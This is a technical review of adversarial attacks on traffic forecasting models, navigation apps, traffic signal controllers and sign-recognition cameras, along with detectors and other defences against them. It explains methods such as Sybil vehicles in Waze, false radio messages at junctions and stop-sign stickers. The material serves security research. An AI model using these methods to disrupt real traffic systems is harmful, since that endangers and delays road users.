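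- **Consistency:** the count for 5 p.m. must be the same when it reappears as history in the 5.30 and 6 p.m. inputs. Standard attacks design a new perturbation for each input and so keep rewriting the past.
- **Validity:** the number of people entering a square cannot exceed the number leaving the squares around it. If five people arrive and only three have left nearby, two have come from nowhere.

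A detector that checked both rules caught every input made with three standard attacks, including PGD, while wrongly rejecting at most 0.5% of genuine inputs. The researchers then designed adaptive attacks to satisfy both rules. They applied the same perturbation in every time interval to pass the consistency check, and matched each false arrival with a false departure from an adjacent area to pass the validity check. Over 99.7% of inputs made this way passed the detector. Making the inputs plausible also weakened the attack, which was the least effective of the four tested when there was no detector to evade.

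The consistency check is less useful against a hacked sensor, because the sensor sends each false value once and that value then stays the same in every later input. The check still limits the attacker, who cannot change a reading after sending it. In traffic forecasting, two successive inputs of 12 readings share 11 of them. A test on recorded data can optimise all 12 together, but an attacker on a live road would have to choose most of them before knowing how the traffic would develop.

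Ali and colleagues also considered an attacker who cannot alter the data directly and has to carry real devices around the city. This attacker can raise the counts but not lower them. Even with up to 15,000 devices, the attacker found it much harder to produce the desired forecast, and the researchers conclude that a physical attack would need an impractically large number of devices.

### The attack objective, term by term

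Zhang builds the requirement of plausibility into the attack itself. In outline, the attacker looks for false readings that maximise

$$\text{false jam} - \lambda_1\,\text{sensors altered} - \lambda_2\,\text{disagreement with neighbours} - \lambda_3\,\text{jumps over time}$$

where each weight λ sets how much one kind of suspicious behaviour counts against the attacker.

The first term rewards a false jam on the target route. Without the other three, the attacker could simply report a standstill.

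The second encourages sparsity, meaning that the attacker leaves most sensors alone. Every altered sensor is another chance of discovery.

The third term keeps each reading close to the value expected from nearby sensors. A sensor reporting 40 mph between two that report 65 looks broken or hacked, but between two that report 55 it looks like the middle of a slowdown. This term conflicts with the second because the attacker can only make the neighbouring readings match by altering them too.

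The fourth penalises sudden changes from one reading to the next. In the earlier example, it would penalise the zigzag's 10 mph jumps much more than the false jam's 4 mph steps.

The attack takes 40 gradient steps by default. For comparison, Zhang ran an ordinary PGD attack on the same corridors with a fixed perturbation budget and 30 steps.

### How an average hides a local error

Most studies judge a forecaster by its mean absolute error over the whole network. Suppose a city has 300 sensors and the forecast is normally wrong by 2 mph at each. An attack raises the error at three of them to 32 mph and leaves the others unchanged:

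$$\frac{297 \times 2 + 3 \times 32}{300} = 2.3 \text{ mph}$$

The error on the attacked route is 16 times its normal size, but the network average has risen by only 0.3 mph. The rise in the average equals the rise in the target's error multiplied by the target's share of the sensors, which here is 30 mph divided by 100.

*Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) reports a similar effect from an attack with a different aim, to disturb as much of the network as possible. The attack changed the speed readings from one of 200 sensors by at most 15 km/h, a variation that occurs often in the data. The average percentage error grew by 15–17% of its original size. At 17 to 22 of the sensors, depending on the forecaster, it grew by more than 30%.

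Zhang tested five forecasting models on three Californian datasets. GraphWaveNet and STGCN use graph convolutions, DCRNN processes the readings in sequence, and STTN and STAGGCN use attention. The Los Angeles and Bay Area datasets contain speeds from 207 and 325 sensors, respectively, and PeMS-D4 contains vehicle counts from 307 sensors.

The table gives the error on the five-sensor corridor. Zhang reports that the network-wide error "barely moves". The last two columns show how much the corridor alone would add to the network average, calculated as in the example above.

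| Data and forecaster | No attack | Fixed-budget attack | Plausible attack | Added to network average, fixed-budget | Added to network average, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles (mph)** | | | | | |
| GraphWaveNet | 4.0 | 8.8 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| STGCN | 5.9 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 | 26.4 | 41.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| STTN | 4.7 | 10.3 | 29.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 | 14.4 | 105.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
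| **Bay Area (mph)** | | | | | |
| GraphWaveNet | 1.9 | 6.1 | 41.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| STGCN | 2.1 | 8.2 | 47.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DCRNN | 2.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| STTN | 2.1 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| STAGGCN | 2.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min)** | | | | | |
| GraphWaveNet | 6.2 | 28.4 | 61.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| STGCN | 7.1 | 90.5 | 64.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| DCRNN | 6.2 | 152.7 | 102.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
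| STTN | 6.5 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| STAGGCN | 6.3 | 85.1 | 137.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The fixed-budget attack is well hidden in most of the speed data. The plausible attack did more damage in 13 of the 15 cases, but it is less likely to leave the network-wide error almost unchanged. In the Bay Area, where forecasts are normally wrong by about 2 mph, the corridor alone would add at least 0.6 mph to the average error unless forecasts elsewhere improved. An operator who tracked the average closely might notice the increase but could not tell from it which road was affected.

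Some of the largest errors would also be easy to catch. If true speeds lie between 0 and 70 mph, a forecast can be wrong by 105 mph only if it is −35 mph or lower, or 105 mph or higher. A simple check on the output would reject such a forecast, even if the input readings were plausible.

### Why adversarial training helps little

A forecasting model gives the same forecast whenever it receives the same readings. Suppose a set of readings sometimes comes from a real jam, after which traffic moves at 30 mph, and sometimes from a forgery on a road where traffic moves at 68 mph. If half the training examples with these readings are forged, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 49 mph, which is wrong by 19 mph in both cases. Training on more forgeries would move the forecast closer to 68 mph, but would make it less accurate for real jams.

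Zhang first tested the adversarial training method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, which uses readings altered within a fixed budget. Zhang then trained the forecasters on the plausible attack. The table shows the corridor error under the plausible attack for eight of the 15 settings, including results for Zhang's defence, VetTraffic.

| Data and forecaster | No defence | Trained on fixed-budget attacks | Trained on plausible attacks | VetTraffic |
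|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, GraphWaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Bay Area, STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Los Angeles, GraphWaveNet | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Los Angeles, STGCN | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Los Angeles, STTN | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Los Angeles, STAGGCN | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| PeMS-D4, STTN | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| PeMS-D4, STAGGCN | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

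Zhang calls the first kind of training "nearly useless" against the plausible attack. In five of the 15 settings, the forecaster did worse with it than with no defence. The training did help the STTN forecaster, roughly halving its error in the Bay Area and cutting it by almost two-thirds on PeMS-D4.

Training on the plausible attack worked much better, removing about two-thirds of GraphWaveNet's error in the Bay Area. If forged and real jams looked identical, the model could only have improved by forecasting real jams less accurately. The forgeries must therefore differ from real jams in some way that a model can learn, probably at the edge of the altered area, where false readings meet true ones.

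### The VetTraffic detector

VetTraffic looks for that trace directly. A detector compares each sensor's readings with what its neighbours imply, taking the direction of traffic into account, and with the way traffic normally changes over time. It gives each sensor a suspicion score. A second component, the adapter, then adds this evidence to the forecaster's input:

$$X_{\text{aug}} = X + \text{adapter}\big([X,\, s,\, PX,\, r_{\text{out}},\, r_{\text{in}}]\big)$$

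Here *X* stands for the original readings, *s* for the suspicion scores and *PX* for the estimate from neighbouring sensors. The two *r* terms measure how far a reading departs from its neighbours in each direction of flow. The system keeps suspicious readings so that it does not lose genuine data to a false alarm.

The underlying forecaster was already trained on the plausible attack, and its weights stay fixed. The adapter starts by adding zero, which leaves the forecast unchanged. In each round of training, the program generates a new attack on the whole system, including the detector. It then adjusts the detector and adapter to reduce forecast error on clean and attacked data, as well as mistakes in identifying the altered sensors. Zhang keeps the version with the lowest error on attacked validation data, so if the adapter doesn't help there, the system falls back on the original forecaster.

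On the Bay Area route from the start of the report, the true speed was 68.1 mph, but the undefended forecast was 31 mph. Training on the plausible attack raised the forecast to 53.9 mph, and VetTraffic raised it to 60.3 mph. For a five-mile trip that really takes 4.4 minutes, the three forecasts give travel times of 9.7, 5.6 and 5.0 minutes. The detector flagged the corridor because its readings were far below the neighbours' estimate and were unusually smooth over time, a result of the attacker's effort to avoid sudden jumps.

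Zhang also checked whether the detector mistakes real congestion for an attack. The detector flagged none of the slowest quarter of clean inputs, compared with 62–100% of attacks. The slowest quarter probably includes a lot of routine rush-hour traffic, and a sudden crash would be a harder test. Zhang accepts that a genuine event could resemble an attack enough to trigger the detector. An operator also cannot tell from a flag whether someone has tampered with a sensor or the sensor has failed.

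### Where the detector gained and where it failed

VetTraffic had a lower corridor error than training on the plausible attack in 13 of 15 settings, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Zhang's description of the experiments names only GraphWaveNet and STGCN as defended forecasters, but the 15 settings cover all five. The stated maximum gain of 6.7 mph is correct only for those two, because the full results include a gain of 9.3 mph for STAGGCN in Los Angeles.

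Two of the 13 gains are below 0.5 vehicles per five minutes, and Zhang repeated the training in only three settings to check for random variation. The comparison also leaves out the older training method, which beat VetTraffic for STTN on PeMS-D4.

Both exceptions to the 13 occurred in Los Angeles, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three networks. VetTraffic tied with training alone for STGCN and was 0.9 mph worse for STTN, where the attacker exploited the adapter. Even where VetTraffic did better, the remaining error could be large. GraphWaveNet's Los Angeles forecast was still off by 26.6 mph, compared with 4.0 mph without an attack.

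To test the defence against an unfamiliar attack, Zhang widened the false slowdown to include sensors two links from the corridor. VetTraffic again did better in 13 of 15 settings, by up to 10.6 vehicles per five minutes. When the slowdown also included sensors three links away, VetTraffic's error for STGCN in the Bay Area rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph, only slightly below the forecaster's 34.8 mph without the detector. Zhang's claim that detection generalises where training does not is therefore too strong for that case.

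*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* warns that attackers may change tactics if they know a detector was trained on earlier attacks. Zhang tested this with an attacker who also tries to keep the suspicion scores low. For GraphWaveNet in the Bay Area, this raised VetTraffic's error from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Zhang considers that a small gain for the attacker, because the error without the detector is 14.2 mph. But the attacker still undid nearly three-quarters of the detector's reduction in error.

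Giving the attacker more computing time had a larger effect. VetTraffic's error rose from 5.1 with 10 attack steps to 23.8 with 80. Zhang takes the steady rise as evidence that the defence isn't merely hiding the gradient from the attacker. The rise also suggests that the main results, which used 40 steps, underestimate what an attacker could do with more steps.

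## Traffic lights and map services fed false reports

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which Google Maps shows a traffic jam on a Berlin street that is empty except for a man pulling a handcart. The cart held 99 smartphones. According to The Next Web, the walk took place the summer before. Weckert would not give the exact date because he feared Google might act against the accounts on the phones.

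He got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam in streets full of people on foot. Gathering the phones took more than a year, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). He borrowed some from friends, along with their Google accounts and SIM cards, and rented others for the day. Every phone had its own account and connection and was running navigation.

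The cart of phones had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, for the trick to work, according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*. When a car drove past with Maps running, the map showed normal traffic on the street again.

Google did not dispute the result. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that the company treats a large number of devices in one place as a sign of a jam. The spokesperson said Google could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". The evidence comes mainly from Weckert's own video and interviews, though Android Authority reports that others have repeated the stunt, once with only 20 phones. The press accounts describe the changed colour on the map but give no count of drivers who took another route.

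Weckert faked a traffic jam by moving many phones slowly, an input obvious enough that he needed no gradient, surrogate or test queries. The phones reported their true positions and speeds, so a check for forged locations would have found nothing. Google wrongly inferred slow cars from slow phones. The advertisers who hid explicit pictures behind noise and blur also succeeded with a simple method.

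### Fake vehicles in Waze

An attacker can create fake vehicles in a navigation app without real phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues did this in Waze, which had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. They first fed invented GPS positions to emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone, but a laptop could run only ten of them. They then worked out how the app communicates with Waze's server and wrote short scripts that sent the same messages. A single server ran 1,000 of these scripted vehicles using 2% of its processor time.

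One slow vehicle on an empty road was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. Waze marked a road with a 65 mph limit as congested when the reported speed fell below 40 mph, and a residential street with a 25 mph limit when it fell below 15 mph. The researchers got the same result on 18 more roads in five US states and British Columbia.

On a busier road, fake vehicles have to outweigh real ones. To learn how Waze combines conflicting reports, the researchers sent groups of slow and fast vehicles past the same point and compared the speed on the map with several possible formulas. This one fitted:

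$$S = \frac{N_{\text{large}}\,S_{\text{large}} + N_{\text{small}}\,S_{\text{avg}}}{N_{\text{large}} + N_{\text{small}}}$$

Here *N* is the number of vehicles in the larger or smaller group, *S* labeled "large" is the speed of the larger group, and *S* labeled "avg" is the plain average over all vehicles. Suppose three fake vehicles report 30 mph on a highway where two real drivers are driving at 65 mph. The plain average is 44 mph, which is above the 40 mph threshold. Waze's formula gives (3 × 30 + 2 × 44) / 5 = 35.6 mph, so the map shows a jam. Giving the majority extra weight protects the service against one faulty phone, but it helps an attacker who can fake a majority of the vehicles.

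A false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by. In one test, three slow vehicles passing every ten minutes kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, even though two fast vehicles passed just as often. Waze reroutes drivers once a detour looks quicker, so an attacker could use a false jam to divert them.

The researchers ran these tests on remote roads in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near, so they also used their own scripts to simulate the "real drivers". They did not show how many fake vehicles it would take to outweigh rush-hour traffic. The false jams appeared on Waze but not on Google Maps. Invented accidents and roadworks did appear on Google Maps, about two minutes later and without verification.

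Wang and colleagues told Google about their findings. An update in April 2016 reduced the location data the app sends, which made it harder to track individual users, as the researchers had done in another attack. The researchers describe no change that would stop a script from posing as a car.

### One false message at a junction

Drivers can ignore a map's advice, but they have to obey a traffic light. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies I-SIG, a traffic signal controller developed with sponsorship from the US Department of Transportation. Equipped vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a roadside computer uses these messages to decide how long each light stays green. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6%.

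I-SIG sorts approaching vehicles into a table by arrival time, from 0 to 130 seconds, and by which of eight lights they need, one for each through or left-turn movement. A planning program then searches for the sequence of green lights with the least total delay. This program is an optimiser rather than a trained model, so the attack on it is strictly false data injection, not an adversarial input.

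The attacker controls one equipped vehicle, which can be parked at a nearby petrol station. It sends a false position and speed that put it in one cell of the table, so there are 131 × 8 = 1,048 possible false reports. Chen and colleagues tried all of them on each of 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and kept the most harmful. At least one false report increased delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, and total delay rose by as much as 68.1%. If I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4% of its former level, a 68.1% increase brings it to 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234 times that level, which is 23.4% more delay than if the city had never installed the system.

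A single vehicle among more than a hundred can have a large effect by sending a false report. The most harmful false report was that the vehicle would arrive very late, and it works because of two design choices. By default, the planner looks only two stages ahead, so each light gets a single green in the plan. The planner also minimizes the number of unserved vehicles before it considers delay. It therefore holds the green for a nonexistent car while traffic on the other approaches waits.

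If the planner looks further ahead, it can leave the late vehicle for a second green, which makes the attack much less effective. The designers had limited how far ahead the planner looks because a roadside computer has only about five to seven seconds to finish each plan.

A second weakness exists while many cars still lack the radio. I-SIG estimates those cars' positions from the cars that do report. If a reporting vehicle has stopped far back in a lane, I-SIG fills the space in front of it with an estimated queue of one car per 6.56 metres. An attacker who claims to have stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane can therefore create about 30 imaginary cars with one message.

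For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues filmed a junction for an hour, counted the vehicles, and simulated the attack with that traffic. Left-turn queues grew until they blocked the through lanes. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. The simulation assumed that the attacker had studied the junction's layout and settings beforehand.

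### A learned controller and an attacker who sees one approach

Newer controllers learn their timing through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its weights towards those that earn a higher reward. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman trained such a controller on a simulated copy of a junction in Cologne. For each of eight lanes, it receives the length of the queue and the waiting time of the first vehicle. Every ten seconds it chooses one of eight combinations of green lights, and its reward is

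$$r = \frac{\text{fall in waiting time}}{200\text{ s}} + \frac{\text{fall in queue length}}{40\text{ vehicles}}$$

where both falls are totals over the lanes. If the total wait drops by 40 seconds and the queues by four vehicles, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The trained controller kept the average wait at 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timing plan.

The attacker can only add imaginary vehicles to the queues on one approach, up to a limit per lane. The attack works as follows:

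1. The attacker records the queues and waiting times on that approach, along with the lights the controller chose.
2. From these records the attacker trains a surrogate to predict the controller's choice.
3. Before each decision, the attacker takes ten steps of projected gradient descent on the surrogate to find the false queue most likely to change its choice.
4. The attacker reports that queue to the real controller.

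The surrogate predicted 79% of the controller's choices. A surrogate trained on reports from all four approaches predicted 99%, but attacks designed with either one caused similar delays.

The table shows average waits in seconds. The first two result columns cover every vehicle in the simulated network, while the last two cover only the lanes at the junction, at the ten-vehicle limit.

| Attack | 10 fake vehicles per lane | 20 fake vehicles per lane | Attacker's approach | Other approaches |
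|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random addition to the queue | 9.8 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Surrogate | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| Largest queue allowed, every time | 17.5 | 28.4 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| Controller's own gradients, same limits | 17.0 | – | – | – |
| Controller's own gradients, no realistic limits | 56.4 | – | – | – |

The two white-box results come from a separate set of runs, in which the surrogate attack reached 16.4 seconds. The attacker in the last row can raise or lower any reported value on any approach, for instance to hide real queues, which no one at the roadside could do.

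The false queue draws green time to the attacker's approach. At the ten-vehicle limit, that approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. The lights also changed less often than usual, so the extra delay did not come from time lost in switching.

### Why knowing the controller hardly helps

Three attackers worked under the same limits. One had the controller's weights, one had a rough imitation of the controller, and one had neither and always reported the maximum. The delays all fell between about 15 and 17.5 seconds, so keeping the controller secret would do little to protect the junction. Removing the limits on what the attacker could change more than tripled the delay, and allowing 20 fake vehicles per lane instead of ten added 11 or 12 seconds. The damage depends on how much false data the controller accepts from one approach to the junction, and Saleh and colleagues conclude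 that the weakness lies in the reporting channel.

A gradient is useful when the attacker doesn't know which way to change each value. At this junction, the attacker can change only two queue lengths, and can only increase them. Projected gradient descent mostly pushes both to the limit, as the simple rule does from the start. Random additions do less damage because they are often too small.

The surrogate still has some use in letting the attacker choose between delaying traffic generally and getting more green time for one approach, but the evidence for this is weak. Every kind of false queue shifted the delay to the other approaches, and random additions produced the lowest wait on the attacker's own approach. With the surrogate, the attacker also sent false reports at only 77% of decisions, compared with every decision under the simple rule, and fewer false reports might be harder to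 detect.

The simple rule would probably do worse against a controller that checked the reports it received. A reported queue that stays at the maximum, or jumps there in ten seconds, is easy to recognise as false. Saleh and colleagues propose limits on how fast a reported queue can grow but have not tested them. With such limits in place, the attacker would again have to calculate what to report.

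The study covers one simulated junction, and the controller in the table was among the more vulnerable. The researchers trained five others in the same way, and the surrogate attack raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds at the ten-vehicle limit. Even with 20 fake vehicles per lane, the controller in the table kept the average wait below the 38.9 seconds of the fixed timing plan. A city that switched to a fixed plan whenever it suspected an attack could therefore make the average driver wait longer than if it had left the controller running.

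### Detecting false travel times

False reports can also affect many roads at once if they reach the service that chooses drivers' routes. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, published in March 2026, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka train a detector for this case. Their simulator calculates the travel time on a road from the number of vehicles *n* on it:

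$$W = f\left(1 + b\,(n/c)^{p}\right)$$

where *f* is the time on an empty road, *c* is the road's capacity, and *b* and *p* set how quickly traffic slows down. With *f* = 5 minutes, *b* = 0.15 and *p* = 4, the trip takes 5.75 minutes at full capacity and 17 minutes at twice the capacity. An attacker who drives traffic onto a road that is already full can therefore cause long delays.

At every step, the attacker can add false delay to the reported travel time of any road. Drivers mostly choose the route that looks fastest. The detector uses only the reported times from the last few steps to decide whether to raise an alarm. An alarm during an attack ends the attack, while a false alarm brings the defender a fixed penalty. The attacker has no perturbation budget, because larger false delays are more likely to set off the alarm.

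Because attackers may adapt to the detector, the researchers train both sides in turn:

1. They start with an attacker who does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm.
2. They train a new attacker against the current detectors.
3. They train a new detector against the current attackers.
4. They calculate how often each side should use each of its strategies so that neither can gain by changing, a balance known as a Nash equilibrium.
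5. They repeat the process from step 2 until new strategies no longer help.

They tested the detector on a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76 road segments, and on two smaller invented networks. Against the strongest attacker they trained, it kept the rise in total travel time to 38% in Sioux Falls and to 35% and 24% in the other two. The paper's conclusion gives a limit of 34%, which two of these results exceed. Travel times were 4%, 14% and 34% lower than with the best alternative defence, which had learned normal travel times but had not trained against attackers.

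Eghtesad and colleagues describe their result as a worst-case bound, but its reliability depends on how strong their trained attackers were. In one respect those attackers were stronger than real ones would be, because they could see every vehicle's position and destination. The defender also had an advantage, because a correct alarm stopped all further false data. A real operator would have to work out which reports to discard, or fall back on historical averages and trusted sensors.

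False alarms are the main open question. The researchers argue that the penalty trains the detector to ignore congestion caused by crashes or large public events. But the number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05% between runs, so ordinary days in the simulator were nearly identical. The results don't show how often the detector would mistake such congestion for an attack.

### What a signed message proves

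A common defense against false messages is to have every sender sign its messages. The US Department of Transportation designed the Security and Credential Management System for this purpose. Each vehicle's radio unit holds a secret key and a certificate issued in advance. It uses the key to calculate a signature from each message's contents, and the roadside computer checks the signature against the certificate. The check fails if someone changes the reported speed in transit, and someone without a certificate cannot produce a valid message.

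The signature check confirms who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the vehicle's reported position is true. Chen and colleagues assumed that the signature system works perfectly, and their attack still succeeded because the attacker used a real vehicle with a valid certificate. They write that the attacker can either break into the radio unit and make it sign false data, or take over another computer in the car and send false sensor readings to an intact radio unit, which then signs them. A car's owner has unlimited time and physical access for either method, like someone removing the restrictions on their own phone.

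Encryption failed to protect Waze for a similar reason. The app encrypted its messages, but Wang and colleagues controlled the phone and could make it trust a relay that decrypted the messages. Weckert did not have to tamper with his 99 phones in this way, because they were genuine devices with genuine accounts.

Signatures make it harder to invent many vehicles, because each one needs a certificate. Wang and colleagues propose another way to limit the number of fake vehicles, which relies on real cars meeting other real cars. When two Waze users are close together, the server tells one phone to broadcast a random name over Wi-Fi and the other to report any names it detects. In highway tests, this worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. A script has no radio, so it can prove meetings only with the attacker's phones and other scripts.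 Over time, the meetings form a network in which fake vehicles cluster together, with few links to everyone else.

The researchers simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. When the attacker used one real phone to link the fakes to other users, a ranking by trustworthiness placed a random fake below a random real user more than 98% of the time. The attacker had to drive around with at least 500 phones to make the ranking no better than chance. The simulation used a model of how often people meet rather than data from real journeys. The method limits only the number of vehicles an attacker can invent. It would still accept reports from a cart full of real phones, and it would not stop a single slow car from making the map show a jam on an empty road.

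To test whether a report is true, an operator needs evidence from a source the sender does not control. Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicles' messages against the road operator's own sensors. They also recommend faster roadside computers and better algorithms for estimating unequipped cars. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, combine such sensors with traffic invariants, which are relationships that genuine traffic should always satisfy. A detector reading that shows an empty lane contradicts a message reporting a car stopped there, even if the message has a valid signature. This check requires a working detector on each approach, and some junctions rely on vehicles' messages because they have no working detectors.

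## Road signs and street cameras under physical attack

A camera cannot verify who made the objects in front of it, so an attacker with a printed sticker can give a sign-recognition system a false input without an account, certificate or network connection. However, the attacker cannot set pixel values directly, as someone with an image file can, because the pattern must pass through a printer, the open air and a lens before it reaches the model.

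### What a printed pattern has to survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main obstacles to attacking a real road sign. As a car approaches, the sign's size and angle in the picture change, as does the light, and dirt may cover the sign or the lens. The background depends on where the camera is, so the attacker can only use the surface of the sign. Printers can't reproduce every colour. A change of one or two brightness steps, which is often enough in an image file, may not register on the camera's sensor, so a physical perturbation usually has to be large enough to see.

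The usual solution is to optimise one pattern over many views at once, a method known as **expectation over transformation**. Eykholt and colleagues look for the sticker design δ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask *M* limits the change to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps that change small. In the last term, *x*ᵢ is one view of the sign, *T*ᵢ shrinks and tilts the sticker to match that view, and *y*\* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The program averages the loss over real photographs taken at different distances and angles, plus copies with altered brightness and cropping. It then adjusts the design to lower that average.

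Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 99% at 5 metres and 1% at 20 metres, while pattern B gives it 60% at both. With the usual logarithmic loss, A's average loss is 2.3 and B's is 0.5, so the search selects B, which works moderately well at both distances.

The middle term, the non-printability score, penalises colours the printer can't make. For each colour in the design, it multiplies the distances from it to every printable colour. If a printer can make only black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1), a grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0, and a grey of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048.

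To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty for changing many pixels. The changes clustered in the areas that most affected the classifier's output, so the researchers placed the mask there.

### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues tested a white-box attack on two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on US signs and one on German signs with US stop signs added. The attack succeeded if the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 (US) or 80 (German).

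| Design | Classifier | Success from 15 fixed positions | Success in frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | US | 67% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | US | 100% | 85% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 88% |

The fixed positions were 5 to 40 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. The graffiti-word attack failed at five of those positions, all within 10 feet. For the moving tests, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

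They also cropped each image around the sign by hand, which a car cannot do. With less exact cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, though the label was wrong at least 90% of the time.

A car needs a detector, which finds signs in a whole street scene before labelling them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the threat for this reason, using data that Eykholt's group had shared. The group then extended its method to YOLO, a widely used detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs and a real car.

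Much of the research still relies on academic models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested the Gtsrb-CNN model with patches along the edges of signs, using A4 prints much smaller than real signs.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether physical attacks on sign recognition work on cars people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars and agreed with the makers not to identify them exactly. The four were among the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign.

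The researchers chose hiding attacks, in which stickers stop the car from reporting a sign. They rebuilt three published attacks, by Eykholt's group, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues, because none of these groups had released its code. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals on academic models, or better. The researchers designed each attack using two open detectors as surrogates and drove each car past the altered signs three times.

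Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign failed on every run. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked on every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

An attack's reported transfer rate poorly predicted whether it would fool a car. Eykholt's method fooled a car despite a transfer rate of only 18.9% in the original paper, while Jia's, with a rate of 89.8%, fooled none of the cars tested. Jia and colleagues had reported success against one unnamed commercial vehicle.

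Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every equipped car from five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so "at most 33.2%" would be more accurate.

### How remembering a sign changes the attack

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars store a detected sign and its position until they have passed it, which is one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

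To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. If the approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch *j* with probability *f*ⱼ, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

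If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches of a vehicle's approach, it has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign in all five and a 97% chance of planting a fake one in at least one. Most earlier studies would have reported 50% for both, because they averaged over the approach.

The table's last two columns compare this average with Wang and colleagues' estimate for a system with a memory. Both figures come from white-box tests on academic models.

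| Hiding attack | Combinations that fooled a car | Average success over the approach | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack can fail if it is weak at some distances. The stickers from Eykholt's group worked every time at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, where the model could classify the sign again.

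Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled has this memory and the car without it resisted every attack. The attacks may have transferred badly to the cars' unknown models. The formula also treats each stretch as independent, but every combination on the real cars either worked all three times or failed all three times. This suggests that success in one stretch makes success in the next more likely. If so, the estimates are too low.

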